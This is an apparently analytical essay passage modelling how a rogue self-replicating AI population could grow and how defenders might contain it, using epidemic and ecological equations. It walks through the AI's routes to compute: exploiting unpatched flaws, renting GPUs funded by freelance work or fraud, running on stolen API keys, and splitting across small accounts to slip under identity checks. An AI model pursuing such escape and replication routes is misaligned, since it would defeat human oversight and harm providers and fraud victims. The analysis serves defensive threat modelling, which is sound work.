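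The rate at which people rediscover flaws offers another way to estimate the stock. If defenders have fixed half of all flaws, and attackers search at random, half of what attackers would have found is already gone. Early estimates put the chance that a second person finds the same flaw at only 1 to 9%, which would suggest a large stock, though later work found higher rates. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found, using data on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, that people rediscover severe flaws more often than others. That favours defenders, because severe flaws are the most useful to attackers. But a high rediscovery rate can also mean that everyone is finding the same easy flaws and missing the hard ones.

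Flaws that are hard to find may last a very long time. According to *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), the rate of discovery falls as a power of time, which is much slower in the long run than an exponential decline. If the rate falls in proportion to 1/t, each tenfold increase in searching time yields as many new flaws as the one before. A person or tool that is good at finding one type of flaw soon runs out of that type, but a different kind of searcher can start again at a high rate of discovery. Capable AI models may have done this with code that people had already searched for decades.

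Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos say that they have settled the dispute with a proof. They wrote a 622-line program that begins with 11 flaws and generates a component with five more each time it runs. After k runs there are 11 + 5k flaws, so the number has no upper limit. The proof is correct, but it doesn't settle the practical question because the program keeps adding new flawed code. Any one version of a browser has a fixed amount of code, and the proof doesn't rule out eventually repairing every flaw in it.

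Their evidence on exploitation matters more here. They cite estimates that attackers ever use only 2.6 to 6% of published flaws, so a shortage of flaws has not limited attackers. In one study of previously unknown flaws, writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days. An AI that could do it in an hour might use many flaws that human attackers have never found worth exploiting.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

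The largest public record of AI searching for software flaws suggests that fixing them is now the slowest step. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software, has outside security firms check many of the results, and reports flaws privately to the code's maintainers. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for 2 November.

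| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. At that rate, November's backlog would take nearly four years to clear even with no new reports. Anthropic removed duplicates from the November totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), but the May totals may still contain some, so the gap between the reporting and patching rates may be larger than these figures show.

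The models had also produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic says the bottleneck is human capacity to check flaws, report them, and design and deploy patches. The patched total counts fixes that maintainers have released, but a machine stays vulnerable until its owner installs the fix.

These figures don't show how many machines a rogue AI could enter. Many of the flaws only crash a program or need someone to open a harmful file, and some affect software that few machines run. Patches also take time to follow reports, so a fast-growing programme will always appear behind on patching. Even so, another AI of similar ability could probably find many of the same flaws, and the unpatched ones would still be exploitable.

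There is some evidence of such overlap. The security company VulnCheck found 18 flaws in Anthropic's published records that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also notes that a group called AISLE found and fixed a separate flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. If AI systems tend to find the same flaws, repairing them removes flaws an attacker could have used, but those still waiting for repair are more likely to be known to the attacker already.

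Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually, as they did with fuzzers, tools that feed a program many generated inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers at first, but defenders now run them continuously on important open-source software. The comparison is reasonable for well-funded projects but weaker for abandoned software and devices without updates, where defenders can't fix a flaw once it is discovered.

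### Proofs instead of patches

A patch removes a flaw somebody has found, whereas formal verification uses a mathematical proof to rule out a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found. Such proofs used to take experts years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make them cheap enough for much more software. An AI's mistakes in writing a proof do little harm, because a small, separate program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs.

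In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, showed this at some scale. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude converted existing fuzz tests into exact specifications and proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq, a proof checker, confirmed the proofs. Claude also found bugs that tests had missed for years, fixed them and proved the corrected versions safe. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which ordinary testing would rarely try.

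In the model with many ways in, a proof permanently closes one of them, whatever exploit the attacker tries next. Proofs that closed three of the ten ways would bring the running example below the threshold. But each proof covers only certain properties and inputs, and these apply to simple programs for one type of processor, RISC-V, in a simulated Linux environment. The software that a verified program runs on can also have flaws. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib revealed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language that version was written in.

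Proofs about code also don't protect against a stolen password or a service that someone has left open. Guan and colleagues' worm gained full control in 55% of attempts against weaknesses like these and 52% of attempts against published software flaws, with each machine weighted equally. An AI facing verified software would probably target the people and settings around that software.

### The race between discovery and repair

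Neither side needs the stock of flaws to be finite or infinite in order to win. What matters is how many exploits work at the same time. If an AI acquires e new exploits a month and each stays usable for T months on average, it has about e × T of them at any moment. Each works on a share q of machines. Putting k = e × T into the earlier formula, and using the approximation (1 − q)^k ≈ exp(−k × q) for small q, gives a susceptible share of 1 − exp(−e × T × q). An infection can't grow if this is below 1/R0, so defenders hold it down as long as

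e × T × q < ln(R0/(R0 − 1)).

If the left-hand side stays above that limit, the AI can reopen machines faster than defenders close them. The limit is 0.41 for an R0 of 3 and 0.02 for an R0 of 50. The table shows how many new exploits a month the AI would need if each works on 5% of machines.

| Average time an exploit stays usable | R0 of 3 | R0 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.7 | 0.13 |
| 1 month | 8.1 | 0.4 |
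| 1 week | 35 | 1.8 |

T starts when the AI has a working exploit and ends when owners have installed the fix. For a published flaw, T is mostly the delay in patching. For a secret one, it also includes the time until a defender finds the flaw and somebody writes a patch, which could be years if the AI uses the exploit sparingly. Reducing T from three months to a week lets defenders withstand thirteen times as many new exploits, even if the supply never runs out.

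Depletion lowers e. If defenders have already found and fixed half of the flaws that the AI would have discovered, e falls by half. Proofs and better default settings reduce q or remove some ways in. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, so it benefits defenders only if patches reach machines soon enough to offset the extra exploits. Anthropic's figures suggest that in 2026 patches were not yet reaching machines soon enough for much open-source software.

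The formula assumes independent flaws, even mixing and a steady flow of exploits, so it can't predict a particular outbreak. A single flaw in software that most machines share could exceed the limit, even if the average is below it. Devices that never receive updates are most at risk, because T is the rest of the device's life. If that is five years on average and R0 is 3, one new exploit every seven months would be enough to sustain an infection among them.

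## What if the AI rents or buys compute instead of infecting it?

A rogue AI that pays for its compute doesn't need to exploit software flaws. Cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour, and an AI with an income and an account could rent them like any other customer. Patching would then do little to slow its growth.

The SIR model's susceptible group doesn't carry over to rented compute. In the model, a host that catches the infection leaves the group for good, but a rented machine goes back on the market when the rental ends, and the same AI can rent it again the next day. Renting also creates no immunity. A provider that finds out what it has been hosting may refuse a particular name, payment card or pattern of use, but the AI can return with different ones.

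Machines that other customers are using are temporarily unavailable to the AI, but they don't set a fixed limit on its growth because it can outbid those customers. Its growth depends on how much it earns, what compute costs and which customers providers accept.

### Growth out of earnings

Suppose there are N units. Each earns e dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run, so together they have N × (e − c) dollars left over each day. If they spend all of it on new units at K dollars each, they add N × (e − c)/K units a day. They also lose N × u units a day, where u is the loss rate. Dividing by N gives

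growth rate = (e − c)/K − u.

The equation does not include the number of available machines. The population size, N, also cancels out, so a population of ten grows by the same percentage as one of ten thousand unless size affects one of the four terms. Crawley and Tanaka derive an equation of the same form for units that work independently. If the units cooperated, the growth rate would depend on N. Their first term is the chance that an attempt to add units succeeds, multiplied by the number of units a success adds.

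As an example, assume e is $50 and K is $100. Let c be $36, the daily cost of one A100 at $1.50 an hour. One A100 is enough to run the 27-billion-parameter model in Palisade's experiment. Each unit has $14 a day left over, so growth before losses is 14/100, or 14% a day. A unit takes about seven days to earn enough surplus to fund another. If units last less than that on average, the population shrinks.

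If units last 30 days, u is 3.3% a day and the population grows by 10.7% a day. It doubles every six and a half days, and one unit becomes a thousand in about nine weeks. The counterpart of the reproduction number is the number of new units that one unit pays for in its lifetime, (e − c)/(K × u), which is 4.2 here.

The margin between e and c is narrow, so small changes have large effects.

| Change | Growth before losses, per day | Average life a unit needs |
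|---|---|---|
| none | 14% | 7 days |
| rent rises 20% | 6.8% | 15 days |
| earnings fall 13% | 7.5% | 13 days |
| both of these | 0.3% | 11 months |
| cost of starting a unit doubles | 7% | 14 days |
| rent rises 39% | none | no life is long enough |

The 20% and the 13% are real price changes from 2026, discussed below.

The equation also assumes that income arrives at once, but clients and freelance platforms usually pay days after the work is done. If payment took ten days, each new unit would need another $360 to cover its rent until then, and growth before losses would drop from 14% to about 3% a day. If a platform that closed an account also kept the unpaid earnings, a unit would have to last about six weeks to replace itself, so freezing an AI's money could harm it more than switching off its machine.

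### Rents and the supply of machines

The example's $1.50 is close to current prices. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks posted prices from 75 providers, gives a median of $1.60 per GPU-hour in November 2026 for the group that includes the A100, and $5.45 for the newest chips. H100s cost $2.74 an hour in transactions in mid-October and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74 an hour, a unit would cost $66 a day and lose money in the example unless the faster chip helped it earn more.

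Some machines are much cheaper. On 3 December 2026, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed a GPU with 48 GB of memory at $0.33 an hour, or about $8 a day. A 27-billion-parameter model fits on it if each learned number takes one byte instead of two. With earnings of $50, growth before losses would be 42% a day, though a slower card would probably earn less.

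GPU rental prices have been rising for most of the year. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the share of listed A100s being rented rose from 74% to 90% between March and September 2026. Providers listed 13% more A100s over that period, but the number left unrented fell by more than half and the hourly price rose 20%. The price rise alone would double the time a unit in the example has to survive. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports price increases since January of 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200. In ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, says the capacity the company has supplied to cloud providers is fully used. The cloud company Nebius expects to sell all the capacity it will open in 2027, according to Ko's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다*.

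These shortages mostly affect large clusters. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to buying drugs, but a rogue AI that runs one unit per GPU needs no cluster. By the end of the year, the shortage of small blocks of GPUs was easing. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents GPUs, attributed the drop to blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed matters little. He said prices for large, well-connected blocks were still rising.

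The total supply is also growing fast. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, most of it on data centres and the equipment in them. By Bloomberg's count, those four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October. A million units at $36 a day would cost $13 billion a year, less than 2% of what the four plan to spend in 2026. If a million units appeared within a few months, finding the machines would be hard, but over several years it would be harder to earn $13 billion a year than to find the machines.

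### Can an AI earn its rent?

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct evidence on paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as floor plans, product designs and animated advertisements. Human judges compare each result with the original professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. The median project paid $200 and the average was $633.

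The best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that it had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model of that name, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The table shows a rough estimate of income, calculated by multiplying each mid-2026 score by the average price. For comparison, it also shows the most that the testers let each model spend on a project.

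| Model | Projects done well enough | Expected pay per attempt | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

An agent that spent up to the limit would have broken even at best. Most projects finished below the limit, so real costs were lower. At Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate, expected pay rises to $261, well above the $150 limit. This assumes that success does not depend on price, which is plausible because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. But a few expensive projects pull up the average. At the median price of $200, Fable 5.2's expected pay is only $83.

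The estimate also leaves out the cost of finding work. The index excludes projects that need direct contact with the client, so it doesn't test whether an AI can win a commission, negotiate changes or get paid. Even the best model fell short on nearly three projects in five, and an account with that record would soon collect refund requests and poor reviews.

An AI might avoid some of this by submitting only its good work, if it could tell which work was good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a leading model, and it passed two to three times as many projects as human judges did. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and the fault was visible only in the underlying 3D file.

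### Scores that a copy would not inherit

Only the developers of these models hold the weights, so a rogue AI would have to use one through an account, at the developer's prices, or steal the weights first. The $36 running cost and the 41.3% therefore belong to different systems, and combining them in the growth equation would overstate growth.

Open-weight models are close to the leading models on some kinds of work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 long professional tasks. Kimi 3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed 43.4%, the same as Opus 5.5 and just below the leader's 45.9%. But testers can verify the outcomes of these tasks, while a freelance client may reject a design because it looks amateurish.

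The strongest open-weight models are large. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 GB even at half a byte each. It needs a server with eight A100s, which costs $288 a day. If eight agents shared the server, the daily cost per agent would fall back to $36, but the provider could then remove all eight by closing one account. An agent running a model that fits on a single A100 wouldn't need to share a server, but it would probably earn less.

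People have already set up agents to pay their own running costs. After OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, users had their agents try to earn money by trading on prediction markets, doing small online jobs, applying for jobs and launching cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these attempts failed. Reports of success are hard to check, partly because some come from people who sell guides to earning money with agents. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an agent that reliably covers its own costs for months, without a person finding it customers, would still be new.

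### When income runs short

Suppose an AI did earn $50 a day per unit from freelance work. Clients spend about $4 billion a year on Upwork, or $11 million a day. If rogue units took 5% of that, the income would support about 11,000 of them. At 10.7% growth a day, one unit would become 11,000 in three months. After that, additional units would only split the same income.

The cheap end of this market is already shrinking. Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers saw AI reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes the median project in the Remote Labor Index. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. Many clients now do such jobs themselves with a chatbot, so they have no reason to hire an AI working under a false name.

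Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but the average contract paid 13% less. Total spending on these contracts rose by about 65%, and more sellers were competing for it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Larger projects could pay for many units, but their clients are more likely to want a video call, references and someone to hold responsible.

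The growth equation doesn't show the effect of competition. Anyone can rent the same A100, run the same open-weight model and offer the same service legally. Such a business loses no units to bans and can borrow money, so it can charge little more than its costs and still grow. If enough businesses do this, e falls towards c and the rogue AI has nothing left to reinvest. Kress says the price of tokens, the units in which companies sell AI output, has fallen by almost 60% since May. If pay for an AI's work fell as far, $50 would become $20, well below the cost of the GPU.

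A rogue AI could avoid this competition by turning to crime. UK AISI found in 2025 that models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. In the United States, victims reported losing about $2.8 billion in 2024 to business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. An AI that took 5% of that could pay for about 7,600 units at $50 a day each. But as losses rise, banks and police respond and victims become more careful, which limits how much the AI could take. Fraud also gives investigators a reason to look for the AI.

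### Stolen keys and hijacked accounts

An AI can also run on compute that somebody else pays for. Crawley and Tanaka list stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid service, as one way to run additional agents. They cite the precedent of cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described a similar crime, which it called LLMjacking. Attackers used stolen cloud credentials to run commercial language models on their victims' accounts, and Sysdig calculated that one victim could be charged more than $46,000 a day. That much money would rent about 1,300 A100 GPUs for a day at $1.50 an hour each.

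An AI that runs on leaked cloud keys needs a way in and pays no rent, as with infection, so it can survive without earning anything. But the machines belong to a provider that can close the account, as with rental. Revoking a key permanently ends its use, much as a new password protected a camera from Mirai, but other customers keep leaking new ones. The security company GitGuardian found 23.8 million new passwords, keys and similar secrets in public code on GitHub in 2024. It also found that 70% of those leaked in 2022 still worked.

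If the AI obtains L working keys a day, each key lasts T days and each supports m units, the population settles at

N = L × T × m.

As an illustration, 20 leaked keys a day that each last five days and support ten units would sustain 1,000 units. Unlike in the rental equation, a steady leak supports a steady population, as a steady supply of machines infected at the factory does, and halving T halves that population. Growth becomes exponential only if the units steal keys themselves, so that a larger population steals more keys.

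Many keys stop working for reasons unrelated to any search for a rogue AI. Crawley and Tanaka count spent budgets, expired credentials and withdrawn permissions among the ordinary losses of a population. A victim who notices a $46,000 bill will act quickly, so an AI would last longer by taking a little from many accounts. GitHub alerts many providers when it finds one of their keys in public code, which shortens T for the most careless leaks.

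When rogue agents use hijacked accounts for AI models, defenders have an unusual advantage because every request passes through the developer's servers. If the developer could recognise the agents, it could cut them all off within an hour, wherever their other software was running. Recognising them would be hard because the largest developers handle trillions of tokens a day, and much of that traffic already comes from automated agents. An AI that lost its access could also switch to another developer, or to an open-weight model if it had a GPU to run it on.

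### Is payment a good place to stop growth?

An intruder deals with a machine's owner at most once, but a tenant has to pay every day or every month, so the provider has many chances to notice something wrong. Payments also leave traces that link units to one another, and a bigger population leaves more of them. If a hundred units share a bank account, investigators who find one can find the rest, but giving each unit its own account raises K. Cryptocurrency avoids the bank, but most cryptocurrencies record every transaction publicly, and an exchange can freeze the coins when someone tries to convert them.

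Identity checks have stopped AI models in tests. UK AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills needed for replication, included a simulated check that asked for a photo of an ID and a matching selfie. In 2025 every model failed it, although the same models could handle cryptocurrency payments. UK AISI expected later models to do much better because image generators were improving, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A person willing to lend their name would also get an AI past the check.

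People who doubt that payment controls would work point out that there are many ways around them. Some smaller providers ask for little more than a payment, and when compute is sold through a reseller, the machine's owner may not deal directly with the user. A front company can pass a genuine identity check because it is a real company with a human director. Some countries may choose not to enforce checks. GPUs are also sold in shops, and cloud companies can't cut off access to a privately owned computer in a rented office.

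Export controls are the closest real test, since they also try to keep certain customers away from compute. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia has also more than halved its list of approved buyers in Asia and requires tracking software from new partners in South-East Asia. Chinese companies still get chips, but they pay more for them. A rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly cost $2.8 million in China.

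In the growth equation, that price matters more than the leak. The population in the example stops growing if its rent rises by 39%, so a control that lets compute through at nearly five times the normal price would stop it, even though the same control would fail if the aim was to keep chips out of a country. Identity checks, bans and middlemen's fees can therefore stop growth without blocking all access. But this works only against an AI with a thin margin. If each unit earned $200 a day, the population could keep growing until rents reached five and a half times today's level.

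Now suppose the AI buys computers with suitable GPUs for $3,000 each and pays $5 a day for each one's power and space. If each computer earns the same $50 a day, the population grows by 45/3,000, or 1.5%, a day before losses, and a computer has to last 67 days to earn back its price. The population would double every six or seven weeks at best, compared with every five days for renting. But higher compute rents would not affect it, and police would have to find each computer. An AI could rent while it was small and buy machines later, which is a reason to apply payment controls early.

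### Rules on who may rent

In most countries, laws against money laundering require banks and other payment companies to verify their customers' identities. Cloud companies generally have no such duty. In the United States, an executive order in January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to require identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud services. The department published a proposed rule in January 2024. It would have required providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models with the potential for malicious use. The rule had not been finalized when the administration that proposed it left office a year later.

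Under the newest American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, companies need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. Data centres that want to avoid needing a licence have to find out whether their large customers are Chinese, but the rule gives them no reason to check someone renting a single A100. The rule's first effect was to free capacity for everyone else. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that Asian providers were looking for new customers before the rule took effect, and that the price of a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October.

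Researchers' proposals often have a similar gap. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies identify customers who use enough compute to train the most advanced models. A high threshold spares ordinary customers the paperwork and still covers such training, which takes thousands of GPUs for months. But a rogue AI that only wants to run copies of a finished model could spread them over hundreds of small accounts and keep each one below the threshold. To catch it, providers would have to check small customers too, or compare records to find accounts with the same owner. Either approach would be far more expensive and intrusive.

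## If hosts do not run out, what limits a rogue AI population?

An AI that rents compute, finds new exploits or enters newly sold machines may never run short of hosts. But it loses units whenever a provider closes an account, an owner wipes a machine or a stolen key expires. The population grows only while it adds units faster than it loses them. Ecologists describe animal populations the same way, as a balance of births and deaths, and the method doesn't require a count of susceptible hosts.

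### A threshold that defenders have to maintain

Crawley and Tanaka begin with units that work independently. Each unit makes one attempt to add units in a fixed interval, such as a day. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, k the average number of units that a success adds, and m the share of units lost in the same interval. Then N units gain k × q × N and lose m × N, so

change in N per interval = N × (k × q − m).

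The population grows if k × q is greater than m and shrinks if k × q is less than m. As in the rental equation, the percentage rate of change does not depend on the population's size.

A unit lasts 1/m intervals on average and adds k × q units in each, so it adds k × q/m over its life. This is the effective reproduction number, and as in an epidemic, the population grows when it is above one and shrinks when it is below one. In an epidemic, the number falls without intervention as susceptible hosts run out, but k × q/m does not fall just because there are more units. Defenders have to keep it below one by making attempts fail, limiting what each success yields, or removing units sooner.

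Palisade's success rates, though measured on easy targets, show how hard it could be to stop the population from growing. If each unit made one attempt an hour and each success added one unit, defenders relying on removal alone would have to remove a third of all Qwen3.6-27B units every hour. If they took the median ten days to find each unit, they would have to block enough attempts that fewer than one in 240 succeeded. If they found each unit within a day, the limit would be one in 24.

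In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes using both methods in sequence. Containment first cuts an AI off from the data centres, networks and power it depends on, and a second step removes the AI.

### How cooperation creates a critical size

Units might also work together. In Crawley and Tanaka's second model, all N units share one attempt per interval, and its chance of success, p(N), rises with the size of the group. A success adds k units for every existing unit, as if one shared discovery let each of them make copies. The equation becomes

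change in N per interval = N × (k × p(N) − m).

To find p(N), they treat an attempt as a search through a branching set of possible actions. Searching one step deeper multiplies the number of paths to check, so the work grows exponentially with depth. They assume that each small increase in depth solves a fixed fraction of the cases still unsolved, and that twice as many units do twice as much useful work. Together these assumptions give

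p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β).

Here p_ref is the success rate measured in a test group of N_ref units. The collaboration gain, β, sets how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. The population breaks even when p(N) equals m/k, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. Solving for N gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β).

In the paper's example, a laboratory tests a group of 16 units, which succeed 10% of the time, but the population needs a 20% success rate to break even. β is 0.035, so each doubling of the group cuts the failure rate by 2.4% of its current value. Lowering the failure rate from 90% to 80% takes almost five doublings, which gives a critical size of about 463 units. The table adds daily figures, which assume that an attempt takes a day, k is 1 and m is 20%.

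| Units | Joint attempts that succeed | Effective reproduction number | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.5 | −10% |
| 100 | 16% | 0.8 | −4% |
| 463 | 20% | 1.0 | none |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.1 | +2% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.4 | +8% |

Here the effective reproduction number rises with the population. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who with a colleague found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. A species that depends on cooperation can die out if too few animals are left, even with plenty of food.

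The laboratory in the example would see its 16 units decline and might conclude that the model can't sustain a population. But if 500 units of the same model escaped together, their population would grow. Five hundred is a small number by current standards, since OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Different kinds of AI could also help each other. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, models two lineages (groups of units with a common ancestor). One might supply stolen credentials and the other computing capacity. Each lineage shrinks by 25% per generation when alone but reproduces faster when the other is common. If both start with 1,000 units, together they reach about 128,000 after 15 generations, whereas either one alone would fall to 13. In this example, a lineage grows only while its partner has more than 500 units. Testing each lineage by itself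 would miss the danger. Cadotte chose these numbers to show that such growth is possible and did not measure them.

### How reliable is the figure of 463?

Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and don't claim that any existing population is near its critical size. The next table shows the example with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
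| none | 463 |
| 16 units succeed 15% of the time | 90 |
| defenders remove 25% of units a day | 2,900 |
| defenders remove 30% of units a day | 21,000 |
| collaboration gain of 0.069 | 88 |
| collaboration gain of 0.025 | 1,800 |
| useful work grows as N to the power 0.72 | 1,714 |
| useful work levels off in large groups | 550 |

Removing 30% of units a day instead of 20% raises the critical size 45-fold, while a modest improvement in the model cuts it by four fifths. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to re-estimate the critical size for each new generation of models. They propose gradually adding agents in a controlled environment and measuring how success at hacking or escape changes.

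Nobody has published such measurements for replication. The gains of 0.025 and 0.069 are Crawley and Tanaka's lowest and highest estimates from OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Each estimate comes from three data points, for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the gains ranged from 0.113 to 0.328, which would put the critical size in the example between 23 and 45. In another study that Crawley and Tanaka cite, success at reproducing software kept rising as groups grew to 1,024 agents.

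These tasks are easy to divide among many agents, but parts of replication are not. A thousand units may find an exploit sooner than sixteen, but they can't make a provider approve an account faster. Crawley and Tanaka also cite evidence that the overhead of coordination can cancel the benefit of working together.

The equation also describes average growth, which can mislead when the whole population's growth depends on one shared attempt each day. In the first table, the population is multiplied by 1.8 on a day when the attempt succeeds and by 0.8 when it fails. At 1,000 units, the average grows by 2% a day. But if 22 of 100 daily attempts succeeded, the population would shrink to about 1% of its starting size. The average grows because a few lucky runs pull it up. For a typical run to grow, the attempt has to succeed 27.5% of the time, which takes about 7,800 units. The gap between average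 and typical growth narrows if each success adds fewer units and losses are proportionately lower, or if the population makes many separate attempts.

### Scarcity and detection

Crawley and Tanaka hold k and m constant, so compute never becomes scarce and a unit is as safe in a large population as in a small one. A population above its critical size then grows without limit. They suggest replacing the constants with k(N) and m(N), which change with population size N.

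If a success opens one server with room for 50 units, it adds 50 units whether 16 or 10,000 units were working on it, but losses still rise with the population. With the success rates in the example and a loss of 20% a day, the population settles at about 30 units. Even if every attempt succeeded, it could not exceed 250. The critical size therefore depends on each success yielding more as the population grows. That might happen with a flaw shared by millions of machines, but not with a single stolen password.

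Compute can also run short gradually. Suppose independent units find it harder to add others as the reachable compute fills up, and k falls in a straight line to zero when C units are running. The population then settles at

N = C × (1 − 1/R),

where R is the effective reproduction number of a small population. With room for 100,000 units and an R of 3, that gives 67,000. This is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the available resources can sustain. The formula is the same as for the SIS model.

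Detection could limit the population to a much lower level, since a larger population leaves more traces. Suppose a population of independent units adds 10% a day and loses 2% a day when it is small, and every additional thousand units raises the daily loss by one percentage point. The population stops growing at 8,000 units, when the daily loss reaches 10%. If every additional thousand units raised the loss by ten points instead, it would stop at 800.

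Detection and cooperation can together confine growth to a range of population sizes. If every thousand units add one percentage point to the daily loss in Crawley and Tanaka's example, the population grows only between about 570 and 7,400 units. Below that range it dies out, and above it detection shrinks it back toward the range. If every thousand units add three points, the population doesn't grow at any size. The units also need some way to exchange what they learn, and a shared message board would give defenders one place to look for all of them.

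Congestion within the population can also limit growth. In a version of the model where coordination becomes harder in large groups, Crawley and Tanaka find that a population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 units. They note that it could avoid the upper limit by splitting into separate groups.

The share of the population lost each day might also fall as the population grows, because defenders can remove only a limited number of units per day. Suppose they can remove 100 a day and the population would otherwise grow by 5% a day. A population below 2,000 units would add fewer than 100 a day and shrink, while one above 2,000 would keep growing. This critical size exists even if the units do not cooperate.

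Air and colleagues think new copies could appear faster than people could find and remove them by hand, which would cause such overload. Defenders could look for large file transfers, unusual GPU use or network scanning, but the copies in the experiment used different transfer methods and settings, so no single signature would have detected them all. Automated removal would help if it worked on many kinds of machine. Whether m rises or falls with N therefore depends partly on how well defenders prepare.

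### When new escapes keep coming

A population with an effective reproduction number below one can still persist if new units keep arriving. Diseases that pass from animals to people but spread poorly between people follow this pattern. *Inference of R 0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, a study of such diseases, calls the resulting short outbreaks "stuttering chains". According to the same study, polio, now close to eradication, also spreads this way.

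Mummah, Hoff and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface*, give the average size of a transmission chain. If R is the effective reproduction number, the first case causes an average of R others, those cause R² more, and the total is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below one. If one AI unit escapes per day, each unit lasts ten days and R is 0.8, each escape leads to an average of five units, including the escaped one. With five new units a day, the population would level off at about 50.

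| Effective reproduction number | Units per escape, including the first | Units running at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 500 |

Most lineages are short even when R is 0.8. If units copy themselves and disappear at random times, 56% of those that escape disappear before making a copy. The population also varies by chance, mostly between about 20 and 80 units. *Modeling spillover dynamics* warns that such swings can look like new epidemic waves when R is below one, so a defender who saw the population double might wrongly conclude that the AI had become better at spreading.

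Defenders can reduce either escapes or subsequent spread. Halving escapes always halves the population, from 50 to 25 in the example. Halving spread, from an R of 0.8 to 0.4, does better, leaving about 17. At an R of 0.5, halving escapes does better, leaving 10 units rather than the 13 left by halving spread. By the formula of Mummah and colleagues, the two are equally good at an R of two thirds if they cost the same.

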